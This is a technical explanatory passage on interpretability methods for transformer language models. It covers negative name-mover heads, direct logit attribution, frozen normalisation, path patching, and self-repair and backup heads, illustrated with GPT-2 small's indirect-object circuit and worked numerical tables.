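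The two negative heads also partly compensate for each other. If 10.7 fails to suppress a word, the model still predicts that word strongly at 11.10, so 11.10 suppresses it more. Noising 10.7 alone therefore understates how much 10.7 normally suppresses the word.

The sign of a whole group's score can also change, depending on what else is ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit together. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so on balance those heads were helping, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the logit difference by less (3.68) than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (4.75).

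A single component can have both helpful and harmful effects, and its score is the net result. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate token heads 3.0 and 0.1 help by influencing what information the S-inhibition heads copy, but hurt by influencing where those heads attend.

### Negative scores from the corruption or from chance

Zhang and Nanda found head 0.10, a duplicate token head, harmful only with random noise. It is the clearest example of a negative score that comes from the corruption. The effect measured by logit difference was also negative, but too small to count as a detection. The noise disrupts the head, so its score under noise is poor evidence about its role on normal text. In contrast, heads 10.7 and 11.10 counted as harmful with both kinds of corruption.

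Using ordinary words as the corruption doesn't remove the problem entirely. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment with three unrelated names, duplicate token head 0.1 had a denoising effect of −0.14 and a noising effect of +0.18. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so denoising inserts a signal that a name was repeated when none was. The negative score reflects this unusual combination. The head helps when a name does repeat, as the positive noising effect shows.

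The measured sign of a small effect can be due to chance. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 had a denoising effect of −0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.020. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 between pairs, so with only 50 pairs the average would be positive about a third of the time. Head 10.7's noising effect with 50 pairs would be about −1.25 ± 0.25, which leaves no real doubt about its sign.

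When many heads are tested, some will also look negative by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, we would still expect three or four to have 95% intervals entirely below zero. Most of these would not look negative again on a second set of prompts, though other heads might. An effect can also be reliably negative but far too small to matter, such as previous token head 2.2's denoising effect of −0.008 ± 0.002.

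### Ranking by signed or absolute value

Ranking components by signed score, from highest to lowest, puts the strongest negative component last, below components that have no effect, while ranking by absolute value puts it near the top. The table shows both rankings for six invented heads whose contributions add up to a clean–corrupted gap of 3 logits.

| Head | Contribution | Rank by signed value | Rank by absolute value |
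|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| C | +1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | +0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| E | +0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| F | +0.1 | 5 | 6 |

The difference is just as large in GPT-2 small. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising results, head 10.7 ranks last of 144 by signed value but first by absolute value, and head 11.10 moves from 143rd to sixth.

Signed ranking works for finding the components that promote an answer. Absolute ranking is better for finding everything with a large influence on it, provided that the table keeps the signs. Without them, a reader can't tell a name mover from a head that opposes it. Taking the absolute value before averaging over prompts, rather than after, gives a high score to a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the rest, but it also makes random variation look like importance.

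Some selection rules implicitly exclude negative components. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares the circuits of a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it. It keeps a component only if ablating it lowers the logit difference by at least 20%. This rule excludes any component whose ablation raises the logit difference, however large its effect.

### Partial circuits that recover more than 100%

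Leaving out negative components can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose a researcher keeps some of the six invented heads in their clean state and corrupts the rest. The table shows how much of the 3-logit gap each selection recovers.

| Heads kept | Highest signed values | Recovery | Highest absolute values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 67% | A | 67% |
| 2 | A, C | 107% | A, B | 17% |
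| 3 | A, C, D | 133% | A, B, C | 57% |
| 4 | A, C, D, E | 147% | A, B, C, D | 83% |
| 5 | A, C, D, E, F | 150% | A, B, C, D, E | 97% |
| 6 | All | 100% | All | 100% |

Heads A and C alone recover 107% because the missing positive contributions of D, E and F happen to nearly cancel the missing negative one, which is the second-largest influence in the model. A researcher might therefore stop at an incomplete circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as an unsolved problem that a circuit with only half of the positive components can seem to restore the full behaviour.

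Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. By this measure, the simpler circuit was more faithful, even though it was less complete. Its incompleteness showed when they removed the same groups of heads from it and from the full model. The full model retained much more of its performance because it still had heads that the simpler circuit lacked.

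KL divergence and the absolute distance from the full model's logit difference both penalise overshooting. Neither reliably detects errors that cancel, as the errors nearly do in the circuit with A and C. KL divergence can detect such errors only if they also change the probabilities of other tokens.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an automatic search for the IOI circuit. When the search maximised the logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold low enough to include many heads that are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

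## How is a component's direct effect on the output measured?

A component's direct effect is the part of its influence on the output that bypasses all later components. Researchers can calculate it from a single run of the model, without a corrupted prompt or patching, using a method called direct logit attribution. They take the vector that the component wrote to the residual stream at the last token and calculate how much that vector alone adds to the logit difference. Path patching measures the direct effect by intervening on the model instead, and under certain conditions the two methods give the same number.

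### Splitting the logit difference into contributions

After the last layer, the residual stream at the last token is the sum of the embedding and all the component outputs. GPT-2 small then applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the vector's 768 entries from each entry, divides the result by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

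Apart from the division by σ, all of these steps are linear or add a constant, so one can merge them into the unembedding vectors. Let u be Mary's merged vector minus John's, and let c be a component's output. Then:

contribution of a component = (c · u) / σ

logit difference = sum of all contributions + a constant

In GPT-2 small, the sum has a term for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and one for the embedding of the last token. The constant comes from the model's learned biases.

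This worked example uses an invented model with three components, two entries in its residual stream, and no embedding term or biases. It normalises with RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their average. The components' outputs add up to (7, 1), whose root mean square is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, and u is (3, −1).

| Component | Output c | c · u | Contribution |
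|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, −3) | 15 | 3 |
| B | (2.5, 0) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| C | (0.5, 4) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 20 | 4 |

The logit difference is 4. A and B push towards "Mary", and C pushes towards "John".

The same arithmetic works for parts of a component. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so its contribution is the sum of the neurons' contributions. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can separate what name mover 9.9 contributes by attending to "Mary" from what it contributes by attending to "John".

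Statements such as "these heads supply 90% of the logit" can mislead because positive and negative contributions cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and split the logit of its predicted token among 46,080 components, each a neuron or a single channel of a head. On a typical prediction, the negative contributions added up to 20 times the net total. A median of 53 components was enough to reach 90% of the net total when the largest positive contributions were added first. Reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution took 23,971 components, ranked by absolute value.

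### Centring the logits

A logit difference needs no centring, but studies of ordinary text often score a single token instead, because there is no obvious wrong answer whose logit they could subtract. McGrath and colleagues, for example, scored the model's most likely next token.

Centring subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit. If a component raises the scored token's logit by 6 and every other logit by 5, centring reduces the component's contribution from 6 to about 1. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from the token's unembedding vector has the same effect.

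Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract a component's average effect on all tokens' logits from its effect on the target token's logit, so that the score reflects a rise in the token's probability instead of its raw logit. The score tracks probability only approximately, because the average gives every token equal weight, however unlikely it is. A head that raises every name's logit equally therefore still gets a positive score for "Mary", although it doesn't favour "Mary" over "John".

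### Freezing the normalisation

The contributions add up exactly because they all use the σ of the intact run. Researchers call this freezing the normalisation. If they actually removed a component, the stream would change and σ would change with it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the exact direct effect by subtracting a component's output from the final stream, normalising again, and comparing the logits before and after. In the invented model, this gives:

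| Component | Contribution with σ frozen | σ after removal | Logit difference after removal | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.54 | 1.41 | 2.59 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.26 | 3.83 | 0.17 |
| C | −0.5 | 5.06 | 4.44 | −0.44 |

Removing B takes away 1.5 at the old scale, but it also shrinks the stream so much that dividing by the smaller σ reverses nearly all of that decrease. The exact effects sum to about 2.3 instead of 4. With only three components, each one has an unusually large influence on σ, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree in real models.

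Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen estimates with the exact effects for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the frozen estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the exact effects, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a fixed number replaces σ. The error in that version was 0, as it must be when the last steps are linear.

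The error depends on which output one scores. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in a logit when a component changes and only the final normalisation responds. With σ′ as the new value of σ:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

The rescaling multiplies the whole logit, so it has a larger effect when the logit is far from zero. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and removing it makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02. A logit difference of 3.56 would then fall by 0.44, close to the 0.5 that the frozen calculation predicts. But Oskin reports that the predicted token's raw logit in GPT-2 small is typically −78, and a logit of that size would fall by 2.07, about four times the prediction. Baroni and colleagues scored the correct token's logit with formulas that don't centre it, so the error for logit differences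 may be well below 49%.

Calculating the exact effect only requires repeating the model's last two steps, so the reason to freeze σ is additivity more than speed. Current software still freezes it. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that freezes the final scale and reports the difference between the full logit and the sum of the contributions from heads and MLP layers. This check can reveal a missing term, but it can't detect the error from freezing. In the invented model, the contributions sum to exactly 4, although B's contribution is nine times its exact effect.

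Some neurons affect the output mainly through the normalisation scale σ, and direct logit attribution with frozen normalisation misses them almost completely. These "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer write large vectors that change all logits about equally. This barely affects the probabilities directly, but the vectors also increase σ, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues took three such neurons in GPT-2 medium and, one at a time, replaced each neuron's activation with its average. The loss rose in the original model, but not in the version with a fixed σ.

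### Path patching to the output

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects by intervention when they searched for the name movers. Their procedure for one head has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original IOI prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Return to the original prompt. Give the chosen head its output from the other prompt, and fix every other head at its original output.
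3. Run the model in this state, letting the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
4. Save the final residual stream.
5. Run the original prompt once more with the saved stream in place of its own, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

Holding the other heads' outputs fixed blocks every path through those heads, which ordinary activation patching leaves open. The last run is unnecessary when the target is the output, because only the normalisation and unembedding come after the final residual stream. It is needed when the target is an input to another head, such as a name mover's query.

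This effect is direct only in the sense that it bypasses other heads, because the MLP layers are not frozen. A change in head 9.9's output can still alter the outputs of the MLP layers from layer 9 onwards, and those changes count towards the head's score. Direct logit attribution excludes them. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a path patching library that leaves the MLP layers unfrozen by default and has an option to freeze them. Using the default, they found the same heads at the two ends of the ranking as Wang and colleagues had, with three name movers at one end and two negative name movers at the other.

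If the MLP layers and σ are also frozen, the intervention reduces to simple algebra. Let r be the original final stream, c the head's original output and c′ its replacement:

patched stream = r − c + c′

change in logit difference = (c′ · u) / σ − (c · u) / σ

The change is therefore the replacement's contribution minus the original's. McGrath and colleagues derive this for whole layers and point out that in zero ablation, where c′ is zero, the replacement contributes nothing, so the drop in the logit difference equals the contribution that direct logit attribution gives.

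With any other replacement, the two methods differ by the contribution of c′. McGrath and colleagues expect this difference to be negligible if the replacement comes from a suitably unrelated prompt. Using replacements from 15 other prompts, they found that the difference averaged roughly zero but varied considerably between replacements. In IOI, a name mover's output on a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie should favour neither Mary nor John on average. If the other prompt instead swaps Mary and John, the replacement favours John. A head that contributes 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the swapped one then has a path patching effect of −6, which is twice the size of its original contribution.

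### Contributions in one run and differences between runs

A component's contribution in the clean run helps explain why the logit difference is 4, but it doesn't show whether the component responds to what distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. That requires subtracting its contribution in the corrupted run from its contribution in the clean run. Since the contributions in each run add up to that run's logit difference, the results of these subtractions add up to the gap between the two logit differences. The table repeats the clean contributions of components A, B and C and adds invented values for a corrupted run.

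| Component | Clean run | Corrupted run | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2.5 | 5.5 | 92% |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| C | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Total | 4 | −2 | 6 | 100% |

B ranks second by its clean contribution but last by the difference, because it favours "Mary" equally in both runs. C works against the clean answer in both runs, but less in the clean run, so its difference is positive. Patching to the output also measures this kind of difference.

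Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that some real components behave like B. Their method starts with direct contributions and then passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed it. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, components in the first layer received a lot of credit, and they still did on control prompts with three unrelated names, where there is no indirect object to identify. The components that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit appeared less often on the control prompts, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6 and by about 15 in layers 7 and 8. The result shows that high credit on a task prompt can come from a component that contributes the same thing whatever the task, much like a constant bias. It doesn't show how large the first layer's direct effects are, because the credit includes indirect routes.

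*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies a small two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1, so its whole output is one logit difference. In absolute terms, the second layer's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much to this difference as the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times as much as an average head. Konda ranked that MLP's 512 neurons by how strongly each one's output weights push on the logit difference, and again by how much its activation differs between the two kinds of curve. The two rankings differed substantially.

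The 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of curve separated them with a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 20 with the strongest output weights scored 0.956, and smaller groups of them scored close to chance. A neuron with a large output weight does little to separate the curves if it is equally active for both kinds. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Konda fitted a new classifier to the first group but used the model's own weights for the second.

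The clean contribution is still useful when no good corrupted prompt exists, or when the goal is to explain the whole logit difference. The difference between runs is better for comparing with patching scores, provided that both methods use the same pair of prompts.

### Components with no direct effect

A component can directly affect the next word only through its output at the last token. As McGrath and colleagues note, output at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head to affect the next word. In the IOI circuit, the relevant outputs of the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads are at earlier positions. These outputs have a direct effect of exactly 0, however much the answer depends on them. The same heads also produce outputs at the last token, which can have a direct effect but aren't the signal that identifies the repeated name.

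Heads that influence other heads can have almost no direct effect on the output, even at the last token. For example, most of the S-inhibition heads' influence reaches the logits through the name movers' outputs, so in a ranking by direct effect it is counted as part of the name movers' effect.

Path patching can find these heads if the target is the name movers' queries instead of the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does this on IOI in a model with more layers. Patching to the output revealed heads that copy names. Patching to those heads' queries then revealed three inhibition heads, and patching to the inhibition heads' values revealed induction and duplicate token heads. In GPT-2 small, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries. This lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the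 clean–corrupted gap for name mover 9.9 and 22.8% for 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for 9.6, so the explanation that S-inhibition heads steer the name movers held for only two of the three.

Ranking components by direct effect also gives no obvious cutoff for which ones to include in a circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that find formulas to fit data, used the same threshold to select circuits by direct logit attribution and by patching. Direct logit attribution produced larger circuits, but the paper acknowledges that the threshold was arbitrary and that another one could have changed their size considerably.

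### The credit given to late layers

Direct effects are concentrated near the end of the model. Oskin examined eleven models trained by other groups and, in each, selected the components with the highest contributions until they accounted for 90% of the net total. If these components were spread evenly, 25% would be in the last quarter of the layers. The actual share was 67% in GPT-2 small and ranged from 55% to 93% across the eleven models.

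In the model that Oskin trained, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 components with the highest credit in each half had nearly the same effect. It changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Oskin concludes that direct contribution overstates the importance of late layers, because they write more directly towards the output. The pattern did not hold in every model trained by others.

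Direct credit is measured in logits, while a prediction either changes or doesn't, so twice the credit need not change twice as many predictions. Removing an early component also disrupts the later components that depend on it, which direct credit excludes by definition. The late layers' credit therefore correctly measures their direct effect, but it overstates how much more the predictions depend on those layers than on the early ones.

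## Why do direct-effect rankings and patching rankings disagree?

Head 8.6 of GPT-2 small adds almost nothing directly to the logit difference on the IOI task. Yet replacing its output with one from a corrupted prompt (noising) lowers the logit difference more than noising any other attention head. Name mover 9.9 writes the correct name directly to the final residual stream, but eleven other heads have larger noising effects.

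Both rankings can be right, because a patching effect includes how later components respond to a head and a direct effect does not. Those components may pass on the head's influence, compensate when the head fails, or cancel part of its output. Even without any such response, the scores can disagree because one may measure how much a component contributes and the other how much that contribution changes between two prompts.

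### The IOI heads under three measures

The table takes one head from each group. The direct effects follow from Wang and colleagues' path patching and from the positions at which the heads write. The other two columns use the effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, divided by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. The corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so this gap should be close to the model's usual logit difference of 3.56, the value the table uses. A different gap would rescale both columns without changing the order of the heads.

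| Group | Head | Direct effect | Recovery score (denoising) | Share lost (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.9 | Large, positive | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Backup name mover | 10.10 | Smaller | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7 | Large, negative | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| S-inhibition | 8.6 | Near 0 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Induction | 5.5 | 0 from the second "John" | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 | 0 from the second "John" | 0.00 | 0.15 |
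| Previous token | 4.11 | 0 from the word after the first "John" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The recovery scores from denoising are much closer to the direct effects than the noising scores are. This is partly because the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so denoising gives higher scores to the heads that write "Mary" directly to the logits. If the corrupted prompt keeps both original names, denoising gives higher scores to the S-inhibition heads instead, and its ranking becomes less similar to the direct-effect ranking.

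### Influence through later components

The last four heads in the table have little or no direct effect because they work through other heads. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers of a Chinchilla model. Early layers had large ablation effects but almost no direct effects, while the last layers' effects were almost all direct because few layers came after them. The two rankings should therefore agree best near the end of a model.

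In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, with each layer's attention heads forming one group and its MLP another. They tested each group on factual prompts by replacing its output at the last token with its output on another factual prompt. In one case, they ran "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and gave the first MLP layer its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

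Over 500 pairs of prompts, this early layer ranked first of the 24 groups by the size of the swap's effect, but only 11th by direct logit attribution. Guo and colleagues then repeated the swap while holding the outputs of the late layers at their original values. This removed 82% of the effect, measured as the mean squared change in the logit difference. Most of the early layer's influence therefore reached the output through late layers, mainly their MLPs, and direct logit attribution counts that influence toward the late layers.

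They also varied what the two prompts had in common. The swap's effect on their scale fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when both prompts were for the same kind of fact, but only to 0.172 when both were about the same subject. The layer therefore seems to carry information about the kind of fact requested. A simpler possibility is that its output mostly reflects the last word. Only one attention layer comes before this MLP, so its input at the last token may contain little else. Swapping its output may therefore be close to swapping "by" for "in".

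### When ablation costs less than the direct effect

If later components only passed influence on, ablation effects would tend to be larger than direct effects. Ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues tested this expectation in 2023 on a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For every attention layer and every MLP layer, they compared two numbers at the last token:

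- The direct effect was the layer's contribution to the centred logit of the model's most likely next token, with the normalisation frozen.
- The ablation effect was the change in that logit when the layer's output came from a different prompt.

For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablating the layer. Outside the late layers, the two were also poorly correlated, so a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to what ablating it would do.

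To find the reason, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same token. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less.

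They then added up the changes in all the later layers. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly regular, with the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounting for 92% of the variation at attention layer 23.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates for disabled components, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues suggested, as a conjecture, that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would reward a model for tolerating the damage.

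Self-repair can reverse a ranking. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 3 and later components restore 70% of it when A is patched, while head B has a direct effect of 1.5 and no repair. A ranks higher by direct effect, but B ranks higher by patching, because patching A has an effect of only 0.9 and patching B has an effect of 1.5.

| Head | Direct effect | Restored | Loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
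| A | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A ranks first by direct effect, but B ranks first by ablation, only because later components restore a larger share of A's effect than of B's. If they restored 70% of both, the losses would be 0.9 for A and 0.45 for B, and A would rank first by ablation too. In this example, A falls below B once later components restore more than half of A's effect.

### Uneven repair of single heads

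Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 how uneven repair is. They ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their definition is:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head that contributed 0.5 to a logit lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One study measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. It found self-repair for many late heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, though on average the repair was incomplete.

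Repair varied widely around these averages, both between heads and, for one head, from token to token. On some tokens, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. Multiplying every ablation score by the same factor, such as three, therefore can't turn an ablation ranking into a direct-effect ranking.

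Rushing and Nanda argue that this repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and can still stand out after losing much of their score. This argument reasonably supports using ablation to decide which heads to include, but it gives weaker support for using it to rank them. It also fails when repair is nearly complete, which they acknowledge can happen on narrow tasks. For example, name mover 9.6 has a large positive direct effect but a negative noising score.

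### Backup or erasure

Ablating a head with a direct effect of 3 can lower the output metric by only 0.9, for two different reasons. A later component may increase its contribution when the head is ablated, or it may have been cancelling part of the head's output before the ablation. The table gives the contributions in each case.

| | Backup, intact | Backup, head ablated | Erasure, intact | Erasure, head ablated |
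|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Later component | 0 | 2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

With a backup, the head supplies all 3 logits in the intact model, so the ablation score understates its contribution there. With erasure, the later component already cancels 2.1 of the 3 logits in the intact model, so the head's net contribution is 0.9 and the direct effect overstates it. We therefore can't determine from a low ablation score and a high direct effect alone which of the two is misleading.

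The later component's direct effect in the intact run helps distinguish the cases, since it is 0 for the backup and −2.1 for erasure. But a negative contribution doesn't prove erasure because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, some earlier component may have caused both the head's positive contribution and the later component's negative one. Ablating the head would then leave the −2.1 in place, and the loss would be the full 3.

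### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads with large direct effects in the ablated model and called the top eight "backup name movers".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was sustaining the logit difference, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing had prevented a rise of 1.11, so other components apparently made up for about half of it.

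A backup is hard to find before the component it replaces fails. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations and gradients as an irrelevant component, and that ablating either one can have no effect. No score based only on this information can distinguish them, whether it is a direct effect, a gradient or a single ablation.

Their method measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It uses the change in the whole output distribution, so it doesn't require the right answer. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the method's results depend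 on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

Comparing direct effects before and after the removal did even better, at 97%, but this comparison has an advantage here because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effects after the same removal. The evidence is weaker beyond these labelled heads. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the new score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

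The name "backup" also fits some of the eight heads better than others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the name movers, as expected of a backup. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 had about the same effect with or without that ablation, which makes them more like name movers that are always active than like backups.

Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for such overlap. Several heads at different depths may be able to do the same job. The earliest head to detect that the job is needed does it, and may also signal that it is done. If that head fails, a later head can still detect that the job is needed and does it instead. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda found that the backups start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally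 read.

The hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda noticed that induction and previous token heads don't seem to have replacements, though they didn't test this systematically. If so, noising would understate the importance of the name movers but not of the heads that feed them, which matches the noising column of the first table.

### Erasure by MLP layers

In the Chinchilla model, the type of repair changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier attention layers, much of the repair came from later attention layers. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the model's top-ranked token less than before. At that depth, the low ablation scores may therefore reflect an attention layer's net contribution better than its direct effect does.

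Rushing and Nanda traced this response to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and measured how each neuron's contribution to the right token's logit changed. On the tokens where the layer repaired most, the neuron that did most of the repair had usually lowered that logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so a score for the whole layer would not have shown that this neuron lowered it.

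A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so erasure by a few neurons is only part of what happens in the layer.

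### Repair by the final normalisation

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron. In the Pythia models, each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for heads in that layer.

The rankings disagree because direct logit attribution holds the scale σ fixed, while ablation lets it change. A head that strongly supports the right token usually writes in a direction that other components share, so removing its output reduces σ and increases the other components' support for the token. Among the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M contributed most, replacing the head's output with its output from other text reduced σ on 91% of them, using its average output did so on 99%, and using zero did so on all of them. Replacing the output of another head in the same layer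 with zero sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

They estimated LayerNorm's contribution at about 30%, but this figure should be read with caution. For each token, they divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect. These ratios became extreme when the direct effect was close to 0, just as recovery scores do when the gap is tiny. They therefore kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects, limited each ratio to between 0% and 100%, and averaged the results.

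Capping makes the average readable but harder to interpret. The paper notes that an average of 30% could partly mean that LayerNorm restores more than the head's entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. The average is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the repair. If later parts of the model restored 70% of a direct effect and LayerNorm supplied 30 of those 70 percentage points, LayerNorm would account for 43% of the repair. The paper treats the average as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

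On the IOI task, LayerNorm repair of the logit difference should usually be small, because rescaling changes the logit difference in proportion to its size, which is only about 3.56. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with the normalisation held fixed, its success rate in separating backups from other heads rose from 94% to 98%, so the backup heads' response isn't a side effect of rescaling.

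### Contrasts and levels

Rankings can also disagree when no later component responds at all. Suppose a model's output is a plain sum of contributions. A component contributes c on the prompt that the model is processing and c′ on the other prompt. Then:

change from patching = c′ − c

change from removing the component = −c

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while removal measures its contribution on one of them. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states this as a theorem and shows that neither quantity bounds the other. A component that contributes −0.1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second has a small contribution on the first but a large difference between the two. A component that contributes equally on both prompts has no difference, however large its contribution.

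In his proof, Khemais constructs a case in which patching any single component reverses the answer but removing any single one does not. With two components and a positive total meaning one answer and a negative total the other, it looks like this:

| | Donor prompt | Receiver prompt | Receiver, first component patched | Receiver, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
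| Second component | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either component changes the answer but removing either one does not, because patching moves the total by 1.5 and removal moves it by only 0.5. Both results are correct, though only the patching result suggests that each component controls the answer.

The construction doesn't support Khemais's further claim that this kind of redundancy is linked to recovery scores above 1. His recovery scores compare the patched run with the donor run, so the denominator is the gap between the two prompts. In the table the gap is 3, and each patch recovers 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. With n such components, each recovers 1/n. Each patch is 1.5 times as large as it needs to be to reverse the answer, but that ratio's denominator is the distance to the decision threshold, not the gap between the prompts. Because the shares of the gap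 add up to 1, one could exceed 1 only if others were negative, and here none are.

In his experiments on a small transformer trained on a lookup task, patching the output of the first MLP layer gave a median recovery of 1.043 and reversed 85% of the answers. Ablating the same site through the weights left 57% of the answers correct. The ablation result fits his theorem, but the recovery above 1 needs another explanation, such as a component that opposed the donor's answer or an interaction with later layers.

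Khemais also suggests that his theorem reproduces the pattern of the self-repair findings without any repair, but it can't account for the Chinchilla results. McGrath and colleagues compared a direct effect, which is a level, with the effect of an ablation that also measures a level, because its replacements contributed roughly nothing to the token on average. In a purely additive model, the two would have matched. The researchers also observed the later layers changing.

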